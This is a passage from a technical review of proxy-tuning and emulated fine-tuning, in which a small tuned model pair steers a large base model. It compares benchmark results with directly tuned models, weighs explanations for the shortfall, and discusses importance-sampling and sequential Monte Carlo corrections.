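The check is a good reason to prefer GPT-4 to human raters working under time pressure. It is weaker support for small differences in error counts, because it tested only whether GPT-4 could tell a flawed response from a sound one. It did not cover the helpfulness scores.

### Proxy-tuning on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues steered the 13B and 70B Llama 2 base models with the 7B pair and compared the results with the official chat models of the same sizes, using established benchmarks and greedy decoding. AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 compares each response with one from an older OpenAI model. GSM is a set of arithmetic word problems. In ToxiGen, the model continues a list of hateful statements, and a classifier measures how often the continuation is toxic. The models answered TruthfulQA's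 817 questions, which invite common misconceptions, both in their own words and as multiple choice.

The table gives the results at 70B in percent. Each share is the steered model's improvement over the base model divided by the directly tuned model's improvement. The last column gives the same ratio for the small tuned model without steering.

| Benchmark | Large base model | Small tuned model | Steered model | Directly tuned model | Gap closed by steering | Gap closed by small tuned model alone |
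|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 91% |
| GSM, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 32% |
| ToxiGen, toxic responses (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 52% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 107% |
| Average | | | | | 87% | 76% |

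The published average is 88.1%, slightly higher than the figure calculated from these rounded scores. It includes one benchmark on which steering closed about half of the gap and another on which the steered model outscored the directly tuned model. Without the open-ended TruthfulQA score, the average would be 79%.

The last column shows how much of the average comes from the choice of starting point. The 7B chat model alone would close 76% of the gap by this measure. The base models scored very low because they received no worked examples and often failed to address the question, so a model gets much of the credit just for answering properly. Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts the small tuned model at 0. On that scale, steering recovered 70% of the remaining gap on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. ToxiGen has no value on that scale because the small and large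 tuned models both scored zero.

At 13B, steering closed 95% of the gap between the base model and the directly tuned model on AlpacaFarm, 77% on GSM, 100% on ToxiGen, 82% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and 105% on open-ended TruthfulQA. The two lowest percentages, on GSM and multiple-choice TruthfulQA, fell as the steered model grew. On GSM, the steered model was 6 points behind the directly tuned model at 13B and nearly 20 points behind at 70B, even though its accuracy had risen.

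Other measurements suggest that the manner of a response transfers best. Steering changed the 13B base model's most probable next token at 17% of positions on AlpacaFarm and 14% on GSM, most often near the start of a response. In the open-ended TruthfulQA responses, the words that gained the most probability typically appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Steering only the first few tokens was not enough, because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

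### More truthful than the directly tuned model

The open-ended TruthfulQA result is the most surprising in the table. Two trained classifiers judge the responses, and a response counts as a success only if it is both true and informative. At 70B, 92.3% of the steered model's responses were true, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model. At 13B, the figures were 90.5% and 87.3%. With 817 questions, the standard error of each difference is roughly 1.5 points, so the 70B result is clearly more than noise, but the 13B result is less certain.

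Refusals explain little of this difference, although a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. At 70B, 7.2% of the steered model's responses were uninformative, compared with 6.2% for the directly tuned model. This 1-point rise is much smaller than the 6.5-point fall in untrue responses.

A habit of disputing the question is harder to rule out. TruthfulQA's questions often rest on a false premise, so a model that readily calls things myths will do well even if it has learned no new facts. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight on the log-ratio from 0.2 to 2, truthfulness rose steadily, but informativeness peaked at 0.4. The prompt also encouraged caution, because the chat models, unlike the base models, received a system message telling them not to share false information. Inside the steered model, only the small tuned model saw this message, so the log-ratio reflected both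 the message and the tuning.

Liu and colleagues suggest instead that direct tuning damages some of what a large model learned in pretraining, and that steering avoids this because it doesn't change the model's parameters. The directly tuned models' scores on the open-ended test did fall slightly with size, from 81.3% at 7B to 79.6% at 70B, although the base models improved. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide a possible mechanism in *Stick to What You Know*. They limited the answers used in supervised tuning to facts that the base model had already learned, and found that the tuned models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, hallucinated less. They conclude that training on answers beyond a model's knowledge drives hallucination. Steering may not avoid this problem, because a small model has learned fewer facts. Its tuning may therefore include more answers beyond its knowledge, and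 the log-ratio could pass the resulting tendency to hallucinate to the large model.

On the multiple-choice version of the same 817 questions, the steered 70B model was 9 points less accurate than the directly tuned one, although it was more truthful when it wrote its own answers. The multiple-choice evaluation checks only the first character of the response, the letter of the chosen option, so a cautious or skeptical style does not raise the score.

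### Tuning for a single task

Liu and colleagues also tuned models of all three sizes themselves, on TriviaQA questions and GSM training problems. This comparison is cleaner than the chat-model one because the small and large models were trained on the same examples with the same settings.

| Task | Large base model (70B) | Small tuned model (7B) | Steered model (70B) | Directly tuned model (70B) | Gap closed from base model | Gap closed from small tuned model |
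|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
| GSM | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 49% |

On TriviaQA, which mostly tests recall, steering nearly matched direct tuning from either starting point. On GSM, it recovered about half of what the large tuned model gained over the small one. The answer format transferred almost completely, but the reasoning transferred less well. More than 99.7% of the steered models' GSM solutions gave the final answer after four hash marks, as in the training data, although the large base model had never trained on that data.

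The near-perfect TriviaQA result depends on how the large comparison model is tuned. Liu and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. At 70B, LoRA reached 75.3% on TriviaQA, 12 points above full tuning. Steering closed only 58% of the gap between the base model and the LoRA-tuned model. Direct tuning can therefore fall short of what the large model can do, and closing nearly 100% of the gap can mean that the comparison model was poorly tuned.

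A steered large model did not always outperform the small tuned model alone. When the small model was tuned for programming, the steered 13B model scored lower. Steering GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test about recent news by 2.3 points.

### Results on newer models

These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are now several generations old. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated proxy-tuning with a newer large model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a pair of OLMo2 models with 1 billion parameters. This is not an independent replication, because Alisa Liu, a coauthor, was also the first author of the proxy-tuning paper. The two model families divide text into different tokens, which would normally prevent combining them. Hayase and colleagues therefore convert each model's predictions into probabilities for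 the next byte, the unit in which computers store text, by adding up the probabilities of all the valid token sequences that fit. They then apply the proxy-tuning rule to bytes. Switching to bytes leaves the target distribution over whole texts essentially unchanged, but the program now normalizes several times within a typical word.

On GSM8K, the same set of word problems, the steered model scored 76.6%, compared with 55.3% for the large base model and 51.9% for the small tuned one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scored 59.5%, compared with 27.8% for the large base model and 35.2% for the small tuned one. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended instructions, the large base model won fewer than 1% of comparisons, and the steered and small tuned models both won 33.5%, so the larger base model added nothing. This fits the earlier finding that scale in pretraining contributes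 more to knowledge than to helpfulness. Hayase and colleagues did not include a directly tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so their results can't be used to calculate how much of the gap between the base model and a directly tuned one steering closed.

Proxy-tuning has done less well in papers that used it as a baseline for their own methods. *Nudging* (2024) describes a simpler way of combining models, in which a small tuned model supplies tokens where the large base model is uncertain. Proxy-tuning scored 53.2, 61.2 and 36.3 in three comparisons on samples of 200 questions per dataset, while nudging scored 58.0, 70.9 and 42.0. Since nudging also combines a large base model with a small tuned one, its higher scores suggest that some of proxy-tuning's shortfall there came from how it combines the models' predictions.

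Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, tested proxy-tuning on factual questions. On TruthfulQA it scored only 2.8, against 29.0 for the fully tuned model and 10.4 for the base model. On PopQA, which tests facts about both famous and obscure subjects, it scored 22.5 against the tuned model's 31.2. However, all of their models have 8 billion parameters and come from the same base. When the large and small base models are the same, the usual proxy-tuning formula reproduces the tuned model exactly, so these scores must come from some other arrangement of the three models. They are a reason to be careful with the formula, but they do not test whether a small model's tuning transfers to a large one.

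### Long reasoning

Since 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length before answering, often for thousands of tokens, with frequent checks and changes of approach. Long reasoning is a demanding test of steering because the token-level rule has more steps at which to drift from the sequence-level distribution.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B reasoning model and its base version, allowing up to 8,192 tokens per response. The reasoning model had learned from examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the large base model averaged 35.0%, the small reasoning model 33.1% and the steered model 42.5%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned directly from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 60.2%. Steering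 closed 30% of the gap between the large base model and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with a range of 21% to 41% on individual benchmarks. It closed 45% of the gap between the large base model and s1.1-32B, which had learned from only 1,000 examples.

The steered model picked up the directly tuned model's style of reasoning more readily than its accuracy. Words that signal backtracking and checking, almost absent from the base model's output, became common in the steered model's. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the average response grew from 835 to 4,343 tokens, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 62.2%, closing a quarter of the gap to the directly tuned model. Zhang and colleagues describe some of the failures. On a geometry problem that called for one key insight, the steered model derived the same conditions repeatedly for more than 1,000 tokens and then guessed. On a problem about a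 game, it correctly worked out that a position with 21 counters was winning, but then listed it as losing and missed the pattern it needed.

Even these results required a change to the plain rule. In the July 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues let the base model write the first 100 tokens alone, because steering from the first token could make the output repetitive. Without this warm-up, accuracy on AMC23 fell to 50.9%, below that of the unsteered base model. Changing the weight on the log-ratio also lowered accuracy sharply, to 36.6% at half the normal weight and 41.9% at one and a half times the normal weight.

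The same version also includes an experiment in which steering beat direct tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained the 32B model on 10,000 correct solutions written by the small reasoning model. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, stayed at 8.3%, whereas steering raised it to 19.2%. Steering with a small model can therefore work better than training on that model's output, even when it works much less well than training on a stronger teacher's output.

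Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, found that steering closed a much larger share of the gap with models tuned by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They also steered Qwen2.5-32B, using model pairs of three sizes, and compared it with a 32B model given the same kind of training. The table shows how much of the gap between the base model and the trained model steering closed.

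| Benchmark | 1.5B pair | 7B pair | 14B pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40% | 82% | 95% |
| AIME 2024 | 38% | 54% | 62% |
| AMC 2023 | 13% | 35% | 74% |
| Minerva | 33% | 87% | 105% |
| OlympiadBench | 31% | 73% | 88% |
| GSM8K | 8% | 50% | 85% |
| Average | 27% | 63% | 85% |

Ouyang and colleagues report 84.1% for the 1.5B pair on Minerva, but their scores give 33%. Part of the improvement from the first column to the second may come from the prompt, since the 1.5B model was trained with a different prompt from the one used in the test. The starting point matters here too. In the average score over the six benchmarks, the 14B pair recovered about half of the gap between the 14B and 32B tuned models, and the 7B pair recovered about a third of the gap between the 7B and 32B tuned models.

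The two studies differ in how much the tuning had changed the model. Ouyang and colleagues gave the 32B base model solutions written by its tuned version and found that the base model's most probable token matched the tuned model's choice at more than 95% of positions. Learning from DeepSeek-R1's long solutions had a much more visible effect, making responses five times as long. The size of the pair mattered in both studies, however. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their 1.5B reasoning model with a 7B one, the share of the gap closed rose from 25% to 68% on the 2024 AIME and from 25% to 64% on AMC23. They do not report how the 7B model did by itself, so it isn't clear how much the large model contributed.

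### What an explanation has to cover

The share of the gap that steering closes varies widely between skills, so steering isn't simply a weaker form of tuning, which would leave every share below 100% by a similar amount. Style, format and refusal of toxic requests transfer almost completely, though the small tuned model often manages these on its own. Reasoning transfers in part, and the amount depends on the tuning as well as the models' sizes. With a 7B pair and a 70B base model, steering closed 53% of the gap on GSM when the pair's tuned model had general chat training and 76% when it was trained on GSM itself.

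The factuality results are mixed. Steered models made more errors than directly tuned models in everyday explanations and chose fewer correct options on TruthfulQA, but they nearly matched directly tuned models on trivia and wrote more truthful answers to misleading questions. Any explanation of the shortfall must therefore also account for why steering sometimes does better than direct tuning.

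## Three explanations of the shortfall

Researchers disagree about why steered models fall short of directly tuned ones. Some treat the token-level rule as good enough, which implies that something else causes the shortfall. Others argue that choosing one token at a time commits the model to openings that lead to bad responses. Still others blame the small models, whose tuning may differ from what the large model would have learned.

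### The case that the rule is good enough

Mitchell and colleagues use the token-level rule in place of an intractable sum. They compare it to an approximation in work that treats learning from preferences as learning an advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) sets out that idea.

Most methods assume that a person comparing two stretches of behavior prefers the one that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues assume that people instead judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available. In their example, every step loses one point, so two paths of two steps each have the same total reward. One path follows the best route, while the other leaves the traveler four points worse off than the best route would have. People would probably prefer the first path.

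A model trained on such judgments learns the optimal advantage, which is how much worse each action is than the best one, so the best action has an advantage of zero. Because the advantage already includes later consequences, an agent that picks the action with the highest advantage at each step acts optimally without planning. In 90 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues shifted the learned advantages so that the best action in each state scored zero. Planning ahead with these scores then performed the same as picking the highest one at each step.

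Knox and colleagues treat a chatbot's whole response as a single action and take no position on whether to handle it token by token. Rafailov and colleagues show that a small pair's log-ratio gives an advantage for each token. Weighting tokens by this advantage accounts for the future, but it assumes that the small tuned model, not the large one, will finish the response. In a grid world that would make no difference, because the best return still available from a square is the same for every agent. With a KL penalty it can make a difference, and the look-ahead term is the resulting error.

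Liu and colleagues need no such argument, because they never mention a distribution over whole responses. They define proxy-tuning at each token, and their stated goal is to match the directly tuned model. An assumption that would justify this is that tuning shifts the next-token predictions of both models equally after every text h:

log D(v | h) − log B(v | h) = log t(v | h) − log s(v | h) + (a constant for this h),

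where D is the directly tuned model. If this holds, the token-level rule reproduces D exactly. Supervised tuning makes the assumption fairly natural, since its training loss is a sum of separate next-token losses. The theory behind emulated fine-tuning makes the corresponding assumption about whole responses, with one constant per prompt. Both assumptions can hold together only if every response has the same product of normalizers. Otherwise, reweighting whole responses would make a perfect imitation worse.

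Some direct evidence also supports this view. Hamidieh and colleagues call their token-level rule an approximation, but they tested one set of models and concluded that normalizing at each token was not what limited their method there.

### What agreement at most tokens shows

Steering also seems to change little, since the up-scaled model and the small tuned model give nearly the same probabilities at most tokens. Mitchell and colleagues measured the difference between the two models by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common.

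They describe this check as qualitative, but the speedup from letting the small tuned model propose blocks of tokens is consistent with it. Blocks of 16 tokens were slower than blocks of eight, as expected if an occasional disagreement made the program discard the rest of a block.

If the rule rarely changes the small tuned model's choice, normalizing at each token may appear harmless. To see why this doesn't follow, write the rule as

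P_tok(v | h) = t(v | h) · [ B(v | h) / s(v | h) ] / Z(h).

Z(h) is the average of B/s over tokens drawn from the small tuned model. The total variation distance depends on how much B/s varies around that average, as a fraction of the average, so it does not determine the average.

When t puts nearly all its probability on one token, the normalizer Z(h) is close to B/s for that token. This is why Z(h) was about 3 in the earlier example, where the rule and the small tuned model both chose "Paris" almost every time.

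These normalizers multiply across a response. Twenty tokens with a normalizer of 1.5 give a product of about 3,300, and ten give about 58. If two responses differed only in having 20 or 10 such tokens, whole-response weighting would favor the one with 20 by a factor of about 58 relative to the token-level rule. If every response had the same number of such tokens, the factors would cancel.

The largest errors can also occur at tokens where steering does not intervene. In the earlier example with colors and shapes, the token-level rule and the small tuned model both give "red" a probability of 50 percent, so the distance between them at that token is zero. The sequence-level distribution gives "red" a probability of 82 percent because of what happens at the next token. Agreement at most tokens explains the faster sampling, but it is therefore not evidence that the approximation gap is small.

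### The case that the rule commits too early

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that combining models properly means combining their probabilities for whole strings, because a language model defines a distribution over strings. They argue that combining next-token probabilities gives a biased approximation.

They illustrate the bias with GPT-2 and two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two sets of predictions should favor people who were both physicists and authors, but the token-level product gives too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The word "a" is likely to come first after either prompt, so the product favors it at the first step, even though few of its continuations are as likely under both prompts as a suitable name is.

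Loula and colleagues call the same problem myopic sampling. When every continuation of an opening scores badly, the program picks the least bad one and continues, but nothing lowers the probability of the opening itself.

The same thing could happen in emulated fine-tuning. A small tuned model might favor starting a problem with a method it can usually carry through. If the large base model would continue that method differently, the small model's tuning and the large model would favor different later steps. Weighting whole responses would then make the opening less likely, but the token-level rule would leave its probability unchanged.

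This view fits the theory behind emulated fine-tuning better. The objective in that theory is the reward minus the KL penalty, and every departure from the sequence-level distribution lowers it.

How much the loss harms answers depends on what the score measures. Loula and colleagues study settings such as code generation, where testing the program can show that an opening led to failure. In emulated fine-tuning, the score B·t/s is computed from the models' probabilities. A low normalizer means that tuning and scale shift probability toward different tokens, which may or may not make the response worse.

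The score can also be noisy because B/s can be very large at unlikely tokens. Mitchell and colleagues tried a filter that kept B/s for the small tuned model's most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 0.95, and set it to 1 for all others. Factual errors fell only from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and stricter filters raised them to about 0.35. Extreme ratios at unlikely tokens therefore don't seem to cause much of the shortfall under the token-level rule. Whole-response weighting might be more sensitive to noise because it multiplies the normalizers of hundreds of tokens.

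### The case that the small models are a poor guide

One explanation is the transfer gap: the small model may not have learned everything that tuning would have taught the large one, and no sampling method can recover what is missing.

Mitchell and colleagues' helpfulness results suggest that this missing part is large. Up-scaling recovered 30% of the difference in helpfulness between the small and large tuned models, while down-scaling, which uses the large pair's log-ratio, recovered 73%. Both use the token-level rule, so a defect that harmed all steering equally could not explain why down-scaling recovered more. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the normalizers also change when the models swap roles, but the simplest reading is that the large model learned something from tuning that the small one did not.

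A log-ratio can also be a bad match for the model it is applied to. In the Falcon family, down-scaling lowered factuality to −2.39 on everyday requests and −1.53 on ELI5, far below the small tuned model's 0. Reduced numerical precision may explain some of this. Another possible reason is that the large pair's log-ratio favored detailed answers that the small base model didn't have the facts to support.

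Up-scaling fell short on programming, for example. Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 models with a 7B model that had trained further on code. On DS-1000, a set of Python problems, they counted a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts was correct. The 7B code model solved 53.6% by itself, and the steered 70B model solved only 50.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining doesn't help once a model has specialized in a domain. But the 70B model that had itself trained on code solved 67.6%, so scale did help when the large model received the training. The responses are long, so the sampling rule could also be partly responsible for the shortfall.

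*CPT* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the shortfall to how developers train the small model. They tune it to predict well by itself, but then use it in combination with two untuned models. It may therefore learn to correct mistakes that the large untuned model doesn't make, and nothing in its training teaches it to correct the ones that the large model does make. The paper's method, consistent proxy tuning, includes the two untuned models in the calculation while training the small one.

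Under this explanation, the token-level rule may sample responses well enough, while the small pair's log-ratio gives too much weight to the wrong ones. The approximation gap would then be unimportant, and the transfer gap would account for the shortfall. Early commitment, by contrast, can explain the shortfall only if the approximation gap matters. Both problems could also occur together, and their effects could add up or partly offset each other.

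### What each explanation predicts

Four kinds of test could help decide between these explanations. The table lists the results to expect under each explanation if nothing else interferes.

| Test | The rule is good enough | The rule commits too early | The small models are a poor guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answers | Shortfall no smaller just because the rule is exact | No shortfall | Shortfall remains |
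| Longer responses | Normalizing adds no shortfall | Shortfall usually grows | Shortfall may grow as errors in the log-ratio add up |
| Exact reweighting of whole responses | Little or no improvement | Clear improvement | Shortfall remains, and answers may get worse |
| Larger small pair | No improvement from better sampling | Shortfall shrinks as the normalizers approach one | Shortfall shrinks as the log-ratio improves |

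Responses that are only one token long are the cleanest test, because the token-level rule is then exact. A single letter at the end of a long written solution doesn't qualify, because the program has already chosen many tokens before it.

Liu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 meets this condition. OpenAI's interface gave them log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news and reweighted the four answer letters. Training the small model on relevant articles raised its own accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%, but steering raised GPT-3.5's only from 54.2% to 56.5%. Normalizing at each token can't explain the smaller gain. GPT-3.5 may already have been able to guess some of what the small model learned, and any shortfall can't be measured without a directly tuned GPT-3.5 for comparison.

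Response length is less informative. If log Z(h) varied independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence between the token-level rule and the sequence-level distribution would be about 0.5 nats after 100 tokens and 5 nats after 1,000. But small errors in the log-ratio also add up over a long response, and tasks that need long responses tend to be harder, so a shortfall that grows with length fits either explanation.

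Exact reweighting tests early commitment directly. It samples many responses with the token-level rule and weights each by its product of normalizers, leaving all three models unchanged. Getting enough samples is difficult. Chan and colleagues cite a result that the required number grows exponentially with the divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. At 5 nats, each prompt needs on the order of 150 samples, and at 10 nats more than 20,000. With too few, a handful of responses carry nearly all the weight, and a failure to improve is weak evidence for or against any of the explanations.

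Using a larger small pair usually helps, as it did in the experiments on mathematical reasoning, but that result doesn't explain why. As the small base model becomes more like the large one, B/s approaches one everywhere, and so do the normalizers. The small tuned model also becomes more like the directly tuned large model. Both the approximation gap and the transfer gap therefore tend to shrink, and both vanish if the two pairs become identical. Separating the two gaps would require exact reweighting at each size of the small pair. Any shortfall that remained would come from the log-ratio.

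## Does correcting the token-level rule change the answers?

If normalizing at every token causes the shortfall, sampling from the sequence-level distribution with the same three models should give better answers. One can approximate this by generating many responses with the token-level rule and then reweighting them. No published study appears to have done this for emulated fine-tuning or proxy-tuning with models of different sizes. In the closest test, which combined several tuned versions of one small model, the correction barely changed the reward and moved the results further from those of direct training. Similar corrections have brought modest gains in methods that force a language model to follow a strict grammar, and less certain gains in methods that combine one model's predictions under two prompts.

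### Weighting finished responses

The correction uses importance sampling, a standard way to estimate properties of one distribution using samples from another. It weights each sample by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. For a response from the token-level rule, this weight is the product of the response's local normalizers, times a constant shared by all responses to the prompt.

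Suppose the program generates 100 responses to a prompt. It multiplies the normalizers along each response to get a weight w, then divides each weight by the total to get that response's share. To produce one answer, it picks a response at random, with probability equal to its share. To estimate the accuracy of the sequence-level distribution, it adds up the shares of the correct responses. Both results are approximate with 100 samples and get closer to exact as the number of samples grows.

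In the example with colors and shapes, the token-level rule would start about 50 of the 100 responses with "red" and 50 with "blue". Each "red" response has a weight of 1.64 and each "blue" one 0.36, so the "red" responses make up 82 of the total weight of 100, which matches their true probability of 0.82.

Unequal weights make a set of samples less informative. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 100 responses, it is 100 if all the weights are equal and 1 if one response has all the weight. In the example, it is about 71.

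Whether the correction improves the answers depends on how the weights relate to quality. Give each response a score, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The definition of the weights then implies

average score under P_seq − average score under P_tok = Cov( w / C(x), score ),

where the covariance is over responses from the token-level rule. The average score rises only if better responses tend to have larger weights. If the weights vary widely but have no connection with quality, the correction changes which responses are likely and leaves the average score where it was. The effective sample size shows how widely they vary: when it is a fraction e of the samples, the standard deviation of w/C(x) is √(1/e − 1).

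### Why the weights become uneven

Each new token multiplies a response's weight by another normalizer, so small differences between normalizers compound. If each response in the example consisted of ten color-and-shape pairs, 100 weighted responses would be only about as useful as 3 equally weighted ones.

The decline is more gradual if log Z(h) varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier calculation. The effective sample size is then about 37% of the number of samples for responses of 100 tokens, 0.7% for 500 tokens and 0.005% for 1,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, it would take about 22,000 responses to match one equally weighted sample.

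Too few samples can also hide the problem. Responses that the token-level rule rarely produces may have very large weights and account for much of the sequence-level probability. If none of them is sampled, the weights of the sampled responses look fairly even and the effective sample size comes out too high.

### Resampling unfinished responses

Importance sampling spends as much computation on a response whose weight collapsed after ten tokens as on any other. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the weights earlier. The program keeps a set of unfinished responses, called particles, and Loula and colleagues describe three steps that it repeats until all of them are complete:

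1. Extend each particle by one token, using the token-level rule.
2. Multiply its weight by the normalizer for that step.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the current one, with replacement and in proportion to the weights, and then make all the weights equal.

The third step copies particles with large weights and drops many of those with small ones. The copies soon differ because the program samples their next tokens separately. Resampling adds noise, so programs usually do it only when the weights become too uneven. Loula and colleagues suggest resampling when the effective sample size falls below, for example, one third of the number of particles, while Chan and colleagues resample when it falls below 90%.

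In the ten-pair example, the program could resample right after each color, because the normalizer for the shape depends only on the text so far. About 82 of 100 particles would then have "red" as their latest color, and the weights would be equal again, so unevenness would not build up from one pair to the next.

That works so well because the conflict between tuning and scale shows up one token after the choice that caused it. An unfinished response's weight includes only the normalizers so far, while the exact comparison would also include the look-ahead term. If the conflict comes hundreds of tokens later, the program may already have discarded the openings it needed. Repeated copying can also leave many of the finished responses with the same opening. Both problems shrink as the number of particles grows, and in the limit the method samples from the sequence-level distribution.

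The extra computing time is moderate for short texts. Chan and colleagues timed the method on a task that requires structured data in JSON. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 0.33 seconds per item on its own and 1.93 seconds when the program combined its predictions under two prompts token by token. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 with 75.

### A test with tuned versions of one model

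Hamidieh and colleagues applied the correction in a setting where they could compare both distributions with a directly trained model. They used reinforcement learning to train 20 versions of Qwen3-0.6B. Each of these experts learned to increase one measurable feature of text, such as formality, readability or vocabulary variety.

To imitate training on a combination of several such rewards, they added a weighted sum of the experts' log-ratios to the base model's log-probabilities at each token. They also trained a model on the combined reward, which serves as the directly tuned model.

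They applied the correction to three combinations, one each of two, four and eight rewards. For each of 16 prompts, they sampled 64 responses of up to 96 tokens at temperature 1 and weighted each response by the product of its normalizers. They did this with the log-ratios at normal strength and again at a greater strength, to make up for the log-ratios partly cancelling when a program averages several experts.

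The table gives their results. The reward change is the average reward under the sequence-level distribution minus the average under the token-level rule, in units based on the standard deviations of the individual rewards. The last two columns give the KL divergence from the trained model as a fraction of the base model's, so 0 would be a perfect match and 1 would be as far away as the base model.

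| Rewards combined | Strength | Reward change | Effective sample size (share of samples) | KL between the two distributions (nats) | Distance from trained model, token-level rule | Distance from trained model, sequence-level distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +0.02 | 53% | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | −0.02 | 48% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.00 | 34% | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
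| 4 | 1.63 | +0.02 | 20% | 1.48 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.03 | 21% | 1.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | −0.03 | 11% | 2.72 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The approximation gap grew with the number of experts and with the strength, and in the last row the 64 samples for each prompt had an effective sample size of only about seven. Yet the reward moved by no more than 0.03 in either direction. An effective sample size of 53% means that the standard deviation of the weights was almost as large as their average, and at 11% it was nearly three times the average. With weights this uneven, the reward could have changed so little only if it was almost uncorrelated with them. Even if the combined reward varied by just half a unit between responses, its correlation with the weights was at most about 0.04 in size.

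The sequence-level distribution was also further from the trained model in all six settings, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that normalizing at each token is not what limits their method with these experts.

Their other results suggest that the size of the combined log-ratio did limit it. At normal strength, combinations of more than two rewards recovered noticeably less of the trained model's gain in reward. With four or more rewards, raising the strength removed most of that shortfall, while reweighting whole responses removed none of it. The training method rescales every reward to a standard size, so a model trained on a combined reward moves about as far from the base model as a single expert does. Averaging several log-ratios that partly cancel produces a smaller move. This mismatch between the log-ratio and the training is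 part of the transfer gap.

The correction can bring the distribution closer to the theoretical optimum but further from the trained model, because the trained model need not have reached that optimum. Measured by the experts' implicit reward minus the KL penalty, which is what the theory maximizes, the correction improved the responses by exactly the divergence in the table. But if training changes a model only slightly, its logits change roughly in proportion to the change in its parameters, and training on a sum of rewards roughly adds the parameter changes that each reward would cause. The trained model's log-ratio at every token would then be close to the sum of the experts' log-ratios, which is what the token-level rule uses. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would account for all six comparisons.

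The uncorrected rule also did well on longer responses. In a test on competition mathematics, where the base model's median response was 433 tokens, Hamidieh and colleagues combined an expert trained for correct answers with one trained for a target length. The combination came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained models' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length, while the best single expert missed by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. The researchers did not measure the approximation gap in this test, but it can't have worsened either result much.

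### How far this carries over to large models

The experts and the base model in this test were the same size and came from the same starting point, so the normalizers reflected how well the experts agreed with one another. A single expert at normal strength would have needed no correction. In emulated fine-tuning, the normalizers reflect how well the effects of tuning agree with the effects of scale, but this test did not vary scale.

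The formula also differs. At normal strength, the base model cancels out of these combinations, leaving a weighted geometric mean of the experts. Its normalizers can't exceed one, but those of B·t/s can. The last row is closest in form to B·t/s because, at a strength of 2, the experts' exponents add up to 2 and the base model's exponent is −1. The correction also increased the distance from the trained model most in that row.

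The choice of rewards may matter more than either of these points. Features such as average word length or the share of adverbs build up gradually over a response, so a poor opening rarely spoils what follows. The argument that the token-level rule commits too early applies to responses whose quality depends on a few decisions, such as which method to use on a problem or which claim to defend in an explanation. None of the rewards in the reweighting test measured factuality, helpfulness or correct reasoning.

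The test was also small, with 16 prompts, 96-token responses and three combinations of rewards. It shows that a sizable approximation gap doesn't always lower the reward, and that closing the gap can worsen the imitation of a trained model. These results may not hold when a 7B pair steers a 70B model.

### An earlier case in which exact sampling was worse

The 2024 experiments by Gareev and colleagues, in which global normalization usually made text less like human writing, applied the correction in a third way, independent Metropolis–Hastings. Their program kept one current response and repeatedly generated a new candidate with ordinary token-level sampling. It switched to the candidate if the candidate's weight was larger, and otherwise switched with a probability equal to the candidate's weight divided by the current response's weight. After 500 candidates, it returned the current response.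 Like the other two methods, this one becomes exact only as the number of candidates approaches infinity.

They also found that normalizing at each token produced longer and less repetitive text than normalizing once, probably because weighting whole responses favors short texts and repetitive ones. In top-k and top-p sampling, the normalizer at each step is the total probability of the tokens that the program keeps, so it is never above one. Each further token can therefore lower a response's weight but never raise it, and the drop is smallest where the next token is easy to predict.

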